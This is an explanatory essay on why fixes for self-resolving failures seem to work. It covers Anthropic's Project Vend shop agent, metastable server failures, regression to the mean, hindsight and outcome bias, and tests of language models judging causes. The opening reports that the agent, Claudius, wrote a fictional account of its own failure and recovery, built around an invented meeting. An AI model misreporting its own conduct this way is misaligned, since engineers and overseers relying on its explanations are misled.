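The staff's objections might have ended the episode, but Claudius made stranger claims after the first objection and returned to normal only after later ones. The invented meeting might also have helped by giving the model a story that fitted both its earlier claims and the fact that it was an AI. Or the date might have prompted the odd behaviour, which would then have ended with the day. The imaginary conversation with Sarah on the previous afternoon counts against that idea but doesn't rule it out. The episode might also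 have faded as new messages replaced old ones in the context.

One episode is not enough to tell these explanations apart, so it is unknown whether the problem resolved on its own. Anthropic did not claim to have fixed it.

Claudius also wrote a false account of its own failure and recovery in its notes. Engineers who asked the agent what had gone wrong would have received a clear but fictional answer. Developers who use an agent's explanation in a post-incident review therefore need to check it against independent records. Anthropic could check this account because its staff knew that the meeting it described had not taken place.

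### What changed in phase two

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop performed much better in its second phase, when weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But Anthropic had also changed many things. It replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and rewrote the instructions. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, use a web browser to compare prices, and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash and an agent that designed merchandise, and opened shops in New York and London.

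Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures. It had told Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Quoted prices tended to rise and delivery estimates became longer, but both were more realistic. This explanation is plausible because checking first would make the quotes more accurate. Anthropic also credited the research tools, better prompts, and separating the merchandise business from the food and drink.

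Anthropic was more sceptical about the chief executive, Seymour Cash. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. Seymour also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A before-and-after chart of discounts alone would have made Seymour look like a great success. Anthropic concluded that the shop might have started making money in spite of its chief executive.

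The customers had also changed. Anthropic's employees had spent months trying to talk Claudius into bad deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that it helped that they had begun to lose interest. Better prompts, a new manager and bored customers could each explain some of the fall in discounts, and the published figures aren't enough to separate their effects. Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test both the phase-one and phase-two set-ups, which is a better comparison because the reporters had not had months to tire of it.

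Anthropic's account of phase two describes no second identity crisis, but this is weak evidence that the changes prevented one. If an agent has one such episode per phase on average, and episodes happen independently, about 37% of phases of that length will have none even without any changes.

### Failures that persist until someone acts

Some failures do not end on their own. In a metastable failure, a temporary problem pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own reactions keep it there after the problem has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Nathan Bronson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general framework for such failures, based on examples from years of running large systems. Facebook's earlier *Solving the Mystery of Link Imbalance* describes one that went unexplained for more than two years, and notes that this kind of failure ends only with outside intervention,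 such as reducing the load or completely rebooting the system.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of how a system becomes vulnerable. A database can handle 300 requests per second. Its operators add a cache that answers 90% of requests, so the service can accept 3,000 per second. If the cache suddenly empties, all 3,000 requests go to the database. The overloaded database answers too slowly to refill the cache, so the overload continues.

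"Metastable Failures in the Wild" documents 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the decade before its publication. In more than half of the cases, retries sustained the failure, as software repeated unanswered requests and so added to the load. Engineers reduced the load directly in over 55% of cases.

AI agents create a new version of this problem. An agent resends its growing conversation to the model at every step. To save work, the server stores its earlier calculations on that text in a cache and processes only the new part. When too many sessions are active, the cache fills up and the server deletes calculations that agents will soon need. It then has to process whole conversations again, which slows every session. Slower sessions stay open longer, so more of them compete for the cache at once.

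Lu and colleagues' server recovered by itself after arrivals rose by a third for ten minutes, but not after they doubled for ten minutes. In the second surge, the typical wait for the first token rose from about 0.2 seconds to about 60. Service was still poor an hour after arrivals had returned to normal, so an engineer who expected the server to recover as it had after the first surge would have been wrong.

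To find out what was sustaining the failure, the researchers created another surge, this time of short sessions, and ran the experiment twice. In one run, they ended all the leftover surge sessions after ten minutes, and service returned to normal within two minutes. In the other, they let those sessions finish on their own. They eventually did, but ordinary sessions kept piling up, and by the end there were 2.4 times as many as in a run without a surge. Because the second run shows what happened without the intervention, the researchers can credit the recovery to ending the leftover sessions.

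Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, found the same pattern in 12 pairs of runs with identical ordinary traffic. One run in each pair also received a five-minute burst of extra sessions. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst stayed degraded until the end, more than an hour later. In two pairs both runs stayed degraded, and in one pair neither did. The size of the burst did not determine the outcome, since bursts of 11 and 13 extra sessions caused a collapse while one of 17 did not. Engineers therefore can't assume that a system will recover from a burst because it recovered from a bigger one before.

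In matched tests on servers that had already collapsed, limiting new sessions led to recovery in only one of seven cases, while pausing some of the sessions already in progress worked every time, within six minutes. Clearing the cache and interrupting running requests, which is roughly what a restart does, can cause the failure, so a needless restart can do harm. When Huang and Liu did this to five healthy servers, one collapsed and stayed degraded.

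People can also learn the wrong lesson from a metastable failure. In 2014, an overloaded locking service brought down Amazon's SimpleDB database. The storage servers kept retrying their requests to the locking service, which added to the overload, and then gave up and stopped serving data. Huang and colleagues report that the engineers blamed the failed recovery on a lack of prolonged retries and decided that servers should keep retrying in future. Unlimited retries can make this kind of overload much worse. About a year later, a similar failure hit another Amazon database, DynamoDB, where servers did not stop retrying. Huang and colleagues don't say that the first decision caused the second failure.

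Engineers at Spotify responded to a surge of retries by adding detailed logging to the error-handling code so that they could understand the next surge. When it came, the logging made each retry use more resources and added to the overload.

Reducing the load can end a metastable failure while leaving the system just as vulnerable to the next one. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticise treating only the symptoms in this way. They simulated a server that can handle 35 requests per step and normally receives 30, with clients that retry every four steps until they get an answer. A small surge passed, but a larger one set off retries that kept the server overloaded indefinitely. They argue that handling original requests before retries can remove the underlying problem.

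Engineers can sometimes work out whether waiting would help. Huang and Liu estimated that, once the cache had stopped helping, each session in their main experiment needed about 78 seconds of server time. New sessions arrived at 0.035 per second, adding about 2.7 seconds of work every second, so the backlog could not shrink. By this estimate, arrivals had to fall below about 0.013 per second for the server to catch up, and even that might not be enough. When the researchers reduced arrivals to 0.010 per second, the backlog stayed roughly the same size. It shrank at 0.006 per second, but the cache had still not recovered when they stopped watching.

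## Why a fix applied at the worst moment seems to work

Engineers usually step in when a failure looks worst. If the measure that alarmed them varies by chance, its next value will probably be better whatever they do. And if they keep trying remedies until the system recovers, one remedy will always come just before the recovery. Both effects can make a useless fix look effective, even when the incident log is accurate.

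### Regression to the mean

Francis Galton's 1886 paper *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* described experiments in which large seeds produced smaller offspring and very small seeds produced larger ones. To see whether the same was true of people, he compared the heights of 930 adult children with their parents' average heights, multiplying the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's. On average, the children were only two-thirds as far from the typical height of 68¼ inches as their parents were. For example, if two parents averaged three inches above it, their children averaged about two inches above it.

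Regression to the mean occurs whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated and someone picks out cases that are extreme on one of them. An extreme value usually owes something to luck, and the same luck is unlikely to come twice. Galton thought children regressed because they inherit partly from more distant ancestors, who are close to average as a group and so dilute the parents' contribution. But his own table also showed regression from children to parents, which dilution can't explain. The parents of an unusually tall man were, on average, only one-third as far from the typical height as he was. (This fraction differs from the one for children because the average of two parents varies less than one person's height.)

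For a measure whose average and spread stay the same over time, the formula is:

expected next value = mean + correlation × (current value − mean)

Suppose users of a chatbot make 100 complaints a week on average, and an alarm sounds when the count reaches 150. The correlation between one week's count and the next is 0.3. After a week with 150 complaints, the expected count for the next week is 100 + 0.3 × 50, or 115. Complaints therefore fall by 23% on average without any fix.

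If the weekly counts in this example follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, the count after a week of 150 will be below 150 about 97% of the time. A fix that prevents a tenth of complaints would lower the expected count to 103.5, so the company would see a fall of 31%, three times the true effect. A change that raised complaints by 20% would still be followed by an expected count of 138, which is 8% below the count that set off the alarm, so staff could record a harmful change as an improvement.

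The formula also applies backwards in time, as it did for the parents in Galton's data, so the expected count for the week before the alarm is also 115. A chart of many alarms would show complaints rising to a peak and then falling, which looks like a growing problem that staff caught in time.

### The last remedy tried

The length of a failure can mislead people too. Suppose a certain fault always ends by itself within an hour, and is equally likely to end at any moment in that hour. Staff respond with six remedies in a fixed order, one every ten minutes from the start, and none of them does anything. Over 60 incidents, their records would look like this:

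| Remedy | Minute when staff try it | Incidents still open | Incidents that end in the next ten minutes | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| Second | 10 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Third | 20 | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Fourth | 30 | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| Fifth | 40 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Sixth | 50 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

The sixth remedy has appeared to work every time staff have tried it. They might sensibly decide to try it first in future, but it would then appear to work only one time in six.

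A fault with a fixed duration is even more misleading. The disabled machines at Booking.com came back after exactly an hour. A team that worked through the same checklist at the same pace in every such outage would see the machines return after the same step.

Other faults produce different patterns. If a fault is equally likely to end in the next ten minutes however long it has lasted, all six useless remedies will have the same success rate. If some faults are brief and others permanent, most of the brief ones will end before staff try the later remedies. A late remedy that often succeeds against the remaining faults deserves more credit, because few of them would have ended on their own.

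The more remedies staff try, the more likely it is that a self-recovery will come just after one of them. If a fault has a 20% chance of ending in any ten-minute period, and staff try a useless remedy at the start of each period, the chance that one will seem to have worked is 20% after one attempt, 67% after five and 89% after ten. Staff who act often also leave fewer gaps in which they could see the system recover by itself. If they credit any action taken in the ten minutes before a recovery, they will wrongly credit an action for about one in six randomly timed self-recoveries when they act once an hour, and for all of them when they act every ten minutes.

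People can also credit the last remedy with the effect of an earlier one that worked slowly. If the second of five remedies takes half an hour to work, the system may recover just after the fifth is applied.

### How much credit a fix deserves

With data on comparable incidents, one can estimate how often a fix deserves the credit. Suppose a share s of incidents recover within an hour untreated, and a share r recover within an hour with the fix. If the fix never prevents a recovery, the chance that it was necessary for a given recovery is:

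(r − s) / r

Suppose that of 100 incidents that receive the fix, 80 recover, and 70 of those would have recovered anyway. The fix caused only the other ten recoveries, so staff who credit it every time will be wrong in 70 cases out of 80, or seven times out of eight.

The computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl call this quantity the "probability of necessity". It is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without an action, given that both occurred. Their paper *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) shows that the formula is exact under two assumptions.

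One assumption is that the fix never prevents a recovery. A restart might do so by interrupting a system that was about to recover. In the example, 30 of the 100 incidents would not have ended by themselves. The fix might have ended all 30 and prolonged 20 others, which also leaves 80 recoveries. It would then have caused 30 of the 80, or 37.5%. If the fix can do harm, one can conclude from the shares that recover with and without it only that it caused between 12.5% and 37.5% of the recoveries.

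The other assumption is that the treated incidents would have recovered as often as the untreated ones if staff had left them alone. This is often false, because staff may save a fix for stubborn incidents. Suppose 70% of the incidents they leave alone recover, but only 40% of those they treat would have recovered untreated. The correct value of s is then 0.4, and the fix caused half of the recoveries that followed it, whereas using 0.7 gives one in eight. If staff instead act at the peak of a passing fluctuation, the formula gives the fix too much credit, because the incidents they treat are more likely than others to end anyway.

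Tian and Pearl also show that ordinary records are not enough without some such assumption. If nobody knows why staff treated some incidents and not others, the probability of necessity could be anything from zero to one, however many incidents the records contain. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends this work to outcomes with several ordered levels, which would allow for partial recovery.

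Courts have often held an exposure responsible for a disease if it more than doubled the risk. As Tian and Pearl explain, an increase that large implies that a given case more likely than not would not have occurred without the exposure. Fixes for faults that usually clear on their own can rarely meet this standard. If 70% of incidents recover untreated, a fix would have to raise the recovery rate above 140%, which is impossible. Even a fix that always works would have caused only 30% of the recoveries that followed it.

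A fix may be worth using even if it causes few of the recoveries that follow it. For every 100 incidents in the example, the fix ends ten, which is a third of those that would not have ended by themselves. If it is safe and takes little time or money, staff should probably keep it in their instructions, with a realistic estimate of how much it helps.

### Hospital patients in Camden

Organisations rarely have a good estimate of s, because they seldom leave serious problems untreated for the sake of comparison. Researchers in other fields have sometimes obtained one and found that before-and-after figures can be badly wrong.

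A small group of patients accounts for a large share of hospital spending in the United States. In Camden, New Jersey, the Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers looked for these patients in daily hospital records and sent nurses, social workers and community health workers to visit them after they went home. The programme became nationally known, and federal money helped other cities adopt versions of it. The published evidence for it was a before-and-after analysis of 36 patients and a study that compared 149 patients in other places with similar people outside the programme.

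*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial run with the Coalition from 2014 to 2017. The trial assigned 800 hospital patients to either the programme or usual care. Patients in the programme received an average of 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of them had returned, compared with 61.7% of those who received usual care.

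If the researchers had looked only at patients in the programme, they would have seen the share with a hospital admission fall by 38 percentage points from the six months before enrolment to the six months after. The entry rules account for this drop, because patients qualified only if they had been admitted at least once in the previous six months, besides their current admission. The share therefore started at 100% and could only fall, and it fell just as far among patients who received usual care.

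Choosing an earlier baseline reverses the result. The share of programme patients with an admission rose by 29 percentage points compared with the period from 12 to 18 months before enrolment. Someone who used that baseline might have concluded that the home visits were putting people in hospital. Both groups had been getting worse until they enrolled, as one would expect, because the Coalition selected people when they were at their worst.

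About 38% of patients in each group stayed out of hospital for the full 180 days, so the trial found no sign that the programme reduced readmissions overall. The Coalition's staff could still easily have thought of each such patient in the programme as a success. At the most favourable end of the trial's margin of error, the programme would have reduced readmissions by about six percentage points and, by the formula above, caused about one in seven of these apparent successes.

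The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The Coalition also aimed to visit patients at home within five days and get them to a doctor within seven, but managed both for only 28%. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* and found that greater participation was associated with fewer readmissions, including a lower readmission rate at 30 and 90 days. The programme may well help people who take part fully. But this is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because the programme was offered at random, while patients largely decided how much they took part.

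Health companies still make the mistake the trial exposed. The 2026 paper *Digital health tools and point solutions* describes how a vendor can enrol people who had a heart attack in the previous year, compare their costs in the years before and after enrolment, and present the fall as savings from its product. Most of these people's costs would have fallen anyway, because they did not need the same emergency treatment again.

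### Dismissed football managers

Football clubs tend to dismiss their managers after a run of bad results, and results tend to improve afterwards. Researchers can't assign dismissals at random, but clubs play often enough to provide many comparable cases. *In-season head-coach dismissals and the performance of professional football teams* (van Ours and van Tuijl, 2016) covers 14 seasons of the top Dutch league. Teams did better after changing their manager, but so did a comparison group of teams that could have changed theirs at a similar point and didn't.

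Besters, van Ours and van Tuijl (2016), in *Effectiveness of In-Season Manager Changes in English Premier League Football*, applied the same method to 15 English seasons. They used bookmakers' odds to calculate how many points a club would have been expected to win so far, given the strength of its opponents. For each change of manager, they looked for another season in which the same club had fallen about equally far short of expectations but had kept its manager. If several points in those seasons qualified, they chose the one closest to the same stage of the season.

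The researchers found comparison clubs for 61 managerial changes. Clubs won 0.21 more points per game after a change than before it, and the comparison clubs also won 0.21 more after the matching date. For the 45 dismissals alone, excluding resignations, the gains were 0.28 and 0.26 respectively. A club that looked only at its own results would have seen a statistically significant improvement, and would have had no reason to suspect that its results would have improved about as much if it had kept the manager.

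More recent Dutch data support the same conclusion. *Dust in the Wind* (Van Ours, 2026) examined seven seasons with 31 changes of manager. Clubs gained 0.21 points per game after a change, while comparison clubs gained 0.38 without one. The difference between these gains could be due to chance.

These comparisons are less reliable than a randomised trial because clubs choose whether to keep a manager. A board might keep one because it knows that injured players are about to return. The comparison clubs would then improve for a reason that did not apply to the clubs that changed managers, which could hide a real benefit from the change. The averages also conceal a lot of variation. Besters and colleagues found that some changes helped and others did harm, and van Ours cites German research by Muehlheusser and colleagues in which a new manager improved teams whose players were of similar quality.

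Dismissing a manager can be rational even if dismissals have no effect on average. In a simple model, van Ours assumes that a club gains nothing unless its manager reaches a certain standard. If the current manager is certain to fall short, the club should take a chance on a new one, even if the new one is likely to be worse on average. Engineers in a serious outage may similarly be right to try a doubtful fix, but if the system then recovers, they can still be wrong to conclude that the fix worked.

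### Speed cameras

Road authorities tend to put speed cameras where there have recently been many accidents. Some of these places are dangerous, and others have just had a few unlucky years. Accidents would fall at many of these sites even without a camera. Accident numbers have also been falling in general, so an ordinary stretch of road would usually have fewer accidents in later years.

Annual bulletins on Scotland's more than 400 camera sites, which began in 2010, compared accidents in the three years before each camera with those in the latest three years after it. Transport Scotland acknowledged that the bulletins had not allowed for either effect.

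Researchers often correct for this with empirical Bayes, which combines a site's own record with the average for similar roads. Suppose similar roads average two serious accidents in three years, and one site has had six. If the two figures get equal weight, the expected number for the next three years is four. If a camera is installed and the site then has three accidents in those years, the raw fall is 50%, but the estimated effect of the camera is a 25% reduction. This is the regression formula again, with the average for similar roads as the mean and a correlation of 0.5.

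The correction can be large. TransportXtra's *If we want safer roads we need higher standards* reports that it lowered the estimated reduction in fatal and serious collisions from 50% to 20% in an official evaluation of British cameras. The evaluation applied the correction to a small group of sites, which may not have been typical.

But the cameras do seem to prevent accidents. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2005), in *Are speed enforcement cameras more effective than other speed management measures?*, studied 79 cameras on British roads with a 30 mph limit. After allowing for regression to the mean and the general trend, they found 22% fewer injury accidents, but no statistically significant fall in fatal and serious accidents alone. *Safety effects of fixed speed cameras* (2015) also found 22% fewer injury crashes at 223 sites in Norway. A later British study, described in Road Safety GB's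 *Speed cameras deliver 'significant reduction in road traffic accidents'*, used a different method with 4,787 randomly sampled comparison points and still found a reduction.

Regression to the mean explained much of the fall in the raw figures, but the cameras also contributed to it.

### When the effect is small

Regression to the mean depends heavily on the correlation between one measurement and the next. For the chatbot that averages 100 complaints and has just had 150, the expected change without a fix is:

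| Correlation between weeks | Expected complaints next week | Fall without a fix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 115 | 23% |
| 0.6 | 130 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 145 | 3% |
| 1 | 150 | None |

A persistent fault can make the old average irrelevant. If a new software version has broken the chatbot, complaints may now average 150 a week, and they will stay there without a fix. A fall to 115 after engineers roll back to the old version would be good evidence that the rollback helped. The same is true of an overloaded server that can no longer clear its backlog. But a single count of 150 could come from a bad week or a broken version, and staff need other evidence, such as the error logs or another week of counts, to tell which.

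Measures that contain little luck also regress less. Suppose a company has many similar customers who average 100 complaints a week each, and the correlation of 0.3 arises entirely from lasting differences between them. If a customer makes 150 complaints in one week, the company can expect about 115 a week from them later. If a customer has averaged 150 over ten weeks, it can expect about 141, because good and bad luck have mostly cancelled out. If that second customer's complaints fell to 115 after a fix, regression to the mean would explain only about a quarter of the fall.

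Finally, there is no reason to expect regression unless the fix was a response to an extreme reading. If a company installs an update on a date it chose months earlier, complaints in the preceding week are as likely to be unusually low as unusually high. On average, they will fall afterwards only if the update helps or something else changes at the same time.

Changes of football manager provide a rough check of this. In *For What It's Worth*, Van Ours (2025) studied them in the five biggest European leagues. He used the quality of each team's chances to estimate how many points it deserved, and separated lucky teams, which had won more than that in their last three games, from the rest. The other teams improved after a change in all five leagues, by 0.24 to 0.42 points per game. Lucky teams showed a statistically significant improvement only in Germany, but each league had just 5 to 11 of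 them, so the estimates for them are imprecise.

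## How hindsight and outcomes distort judgement of a fix

Regression to the mean can mislead even someone who reads the figures impartially. Once people know how an incident ended, they also tend to think they could have foreseen the ending (hindsight bias) and to judge a decision by its result (outcome bias). When most failures end on their own, people tend to believe in remedies that do nothing.

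### The diagnosis that looks obvious afterwards

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read only this passage. Others also read a final sentence stating an outcome, which differed between groups and was false for most of them. All then estimated how likely each of four possible outcomes had been, given the facts in the passage.

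Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Across four events and 24 comparisons, reading an ending always made it seem more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. One fact in the passage was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students rated its relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale if they had read that the British won, and 4.1 if they had read that the Gurkhas won.

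In the second experiment, students read an ending but had to answer as if they hadn't. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points too high. In the third, students had to guess the answers of others who did not know the ending, and they overshot by 8.7 points.

People also misremember their own predictions. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Two weeks to six months after the visits, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened.

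Suppose that at two o'clock the invented chatbot's logs contain a memory warning, a slow network link and a burst of traffic. The engineers don't know which of these matters, and they restart a server. Once the chatbot's answers return to normal, the memory warning fits the recovery best, because a restart frees memory. It will probably seem more important than it did at two o'clock, and the other two clues will probably seem irrelevant. When the engineers write their review a week later, they may sincerely remember having suspected the memory all along.

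Learning from an outcome can be reasonable. Fischhoff accepts that someone who has seen several similar wars should consider a Gurkha victory more likely after seeing another one. A recovery after a restart is likewise some evidence about the fault, but it's a mistake to think the evidence already pointed to a memory problem before the restart. People who underestimate how much an incident surprised them will see little reason to doubt the ideas they used to explain it.

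Attempts to repeat the 1975 results have had mixed success. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people. They found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications. But *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no statistically significant effect. Their pooled estimate across all comparisons was only 0.12 standard deviations. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but this may be the same Brazilian study, because the descriptions are so similar.

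The size of hindsight bias therefore seems to depend a lot on the participants and the materials. None of these experiments tested engineers judging an incident, so the 10.8 points are not a guide to how much hindsight will distort a post-incident review.

### The lucky remedy that looks like a sound decision

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 American students to judge medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the quality of the physician's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

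The physician's decision received an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across seven such pairs of cases, decisions with good outcomes scored 0.70 higher. Seven of the eight students the researchers questioned afterwards said outcomes should not count, but those seven also showed the bias.

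The researchers found the same bias in simple gambles, where nobody could suspect that the decision-maker had extra information. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 if they learned that it would have won.

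Outcome bias has held up better than hindsight bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The difference was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. People also held the decision-maker more responsible for a success than for a failure.

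Most participants in this replication thought that outcomes should count, so some may have taken a "correct" decision to mean one that turned out well. But the 44 who said that outcomes should not count also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

Suppose an engineer installs an untested patch on the chatbot's servers without looking at the logs, and the chatbot recovers by itself ten minutes later. Colleagues will probably remember the engineer as decisive. If the outage had continued for three hours, they might have called the same patch reckless. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when one doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Reviewers with no record of what the engineer knew at the time will have little other evidence.

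Outcome bias can also discourage people from waiting. Suppose nine in ten failures of a certain kind end on their own within ten minutes, so engineers sensibly wait ten minutes before intervening. One time in ten the failure continues, and the wait then looks negligent. If the engineers expect to be criticised for waiting, they will probably act sooner next time and see fewer failures end without help.

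### Why a useless remedy seems to work

Psychologists call a mistaken belief that one thing causes another a causal illusion. Helena Matute, Fernando Blanco and their colleagues study it with a computer game in which people play a doctor testing a new drug. In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (Martínez, Matute and colleagues, 2024), players see 40 invented patients one at a time. They decide whether to give each patient the drug, then learn whether the patient feels better. Three-quarters of the patients recover whether or not they get the drug. At the end, players rate the drug from 0 (not effective at all) to 100 (totally effective).

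The correct effectiveness rating is 0, but people tend to rate the drug as at least somewhat effective. This illusion is strongest when most patients recover anyway, which is why the researchers chose a high recovery rate. It also tends to be stronger in people who give the drug often, because they see few patients recover without it. Players with no special training gave it to about two-thirds of the patients.

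The usual measure of whether a treatment makes a difference is ΔP ("delta P"):

ΔP = P(recovery given treatment) − P(recovery given no treatment)

Suppose the chatbot has failed 50 times, and staff have recorded what they did and whether it recovered within an hour:

| | Recovered | Still failing |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff restarted a server** | 32 | 8 |
| **Staff left it alone** | 8 | 2 |

The chatbot recovered in 32 of 40 incidents with a restart and in 8 of 10 without one. Both rates are 80%, so ΔP, the difference between them, is zero, and there is no sign in the records that restarting helps. But staff have seen a restart followed by a recovery 32 times, at least four times as often as any other combination. If they had restarted the server in 25 incidents and left it alone in the other 25, they would have seen 20 recoveries with a restart and 20 without, and the restart would have looked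 much less effective.

(ΔP is the r − s of the earlier formula for how often a fix deserves the credit, and it depends on the same assumption that treated and untreated incidents are otherwise alike.)

People are quite good at noticing a real difference between the two rates, according to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*. They go wrong mainly when there is no difference. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* found that this mistake can survive a long series of cases, so experience does not reliably correct it.

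Some of the measured illusion of causation may come from the rating scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, people can't rate a useless drug too low, so a careless or cautious answer above 0 also counts as an illusion. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* criticises the standard experiments on these grounds.

Incident response is a difficult version of the drug game, because staff treat almost every serious failure that lasts. If they restart the server in all 50 incidents, the bottom row of the table is empty and nobody can calculate ΔP. With one untreated incident, ΔP will be about −0.2 if the chatbot recovered and 0.8 if it didn't. Even with five untreated incidents, a useless restart would appear to raise the recovery rate by 20 percentage points or more about a quarter of the time.

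Ranganathan and colleagues found that staff at Microsoft left some serious incidents alone. But many of these incidents probably ended before anyone had time to act, so they are a poor guide to how longer ones would have gone without a fix.

### Training people to look for untreated cases

Martínez and colleagues tested a 90-minute lesson against causal illusions with 1,668 pupils in 40 Spanish schools. The instructors first handed out a metal ring, which they falsely claimed improved physical and mental performance, and had the pupils solve puzzles while wearing it. Two volunteers also did balance and flexibility exercises, first without the ring and then with it, so practice alone could improve the second attempt. About 90% of the pupils concluded that the ring worked at least a little.

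The instructors then admitted that it did nothing, and explained what a fair test would have looked like. Most colds go away anyway, so testing a cold remedy means comparing people who take it with people who don't. The two groups must also be otherwise similar. Comparing fertilised plants in rainy Bilbao with untreated plants in the Sahara doesn't show that the fertiliser works.

Pupils in the comparison group attended an astronomy workshop instead. Both groups then played the drug game. The trained pupils rated the useless drug 0.48 standard deviations lower and gave it to 53% of patients, compared with 66% in the comparison group. About a third of the improvement in their ratings was associated with treating fewer patients. Both groups gave similar ratings to a different drug that raised the recovery rate from 12.5% to 75%, so the lesson had not made pupils sceptical of everything.

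Six months later, the researchers tested 353 pupils with a new story about injections that make hostile aliens harmless. Pupils who had taken the lesson still did better than those who had not, but the difference had fallen to 0.27 standard deviations. The researchers calculated that about half of the original effect remained.

This is a good result for one lesson, especially as the second test looked so different from the first. But the lesson reduced the illusion without removing it, and engineers have a harder task than the pupils, who could leave an imaginary patient untreated without harming anyone. An engineer who leaves a chatbot broken is accountable to real users. For engineers, the more useful habit is probably to ask what happened in comparable incidents that nobody tried to fix, and to be less confident in a fix when they can't find any.

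### Language models as judges of cause

Companies now use language models to help investigate incidents, so it matters whether the models make the same mistakes. The evidence is mixed, partly because the tests measure different things and the models have changed quickly.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, turned the drug game into 1,000 written lists of 20 to 100 patients. In every list, patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment. The researchers asked three models to rate the treatment, and all three usually gave it some credit:

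| Model | Average rating (0 is correct) | Share of answers that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 76 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 20.5% |

Invented names for the diseases and drugs did not lower the ratings, so the models were not just relying on what they knew about real medicines. Carro and colleagues did not test people on the same lists or prompt the models to reason step by step, and they warn that models may avoid the ends of a rating scale. All three models are now old, and a current one could easily count the four cells and compare the rates, so these results may be weak evidence about the models companies use today.

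*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) is more favourable to the models. It found that, when a problem states what causes what, most language models follow the stated rules more closely than people do. People more often attribute an outcome to a cause the problem doesn't mention. Following the stated rules helps in a logic puzzle but could be a weakness in an incident review, because a self-recovery often has a cause that nobody has written down, such as the hidden one-hour timer at Booking.com. A model that considers only the listed causes might be more likely to credit the fix.

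*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, October 2026) tested whether models draw false lessons from chance outcomes. Many AI agents write themselves notes after a task and read them before the next one. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, each with two interchangeable tools. A log of at least 180 runs of each tool showed that one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. A model read about one further run, in which the tool had succeeded or failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the result of that run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

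After reading a lesson that a model had written about one unlucky failure of the better tool, the 11 models switched to the worse tool in 11.6% of cases on average, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. The lesson from a single failure could therefore outweigh hundreds of recorded runs. In some cases switching was defensible, because a recent failure might mean that the tool had just broken. The lesson raised the switching rate by about 18 percentage points when the log left this possibility open, and by about 4 when the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events.

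After an unlucky failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that a single failure was "expected variance" and that it did not show the choice had been wrong.

When the worse tool succeeds by luck, the situation is closer to false credit, and the lessons drawn from those successes did almost no harm. The models chose the worse tool in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. But they had long records showing how often each tool worked. Someone investigating an outage rarely has a comparable record of failures that nobody tried to fix, and the models might do worse without one.

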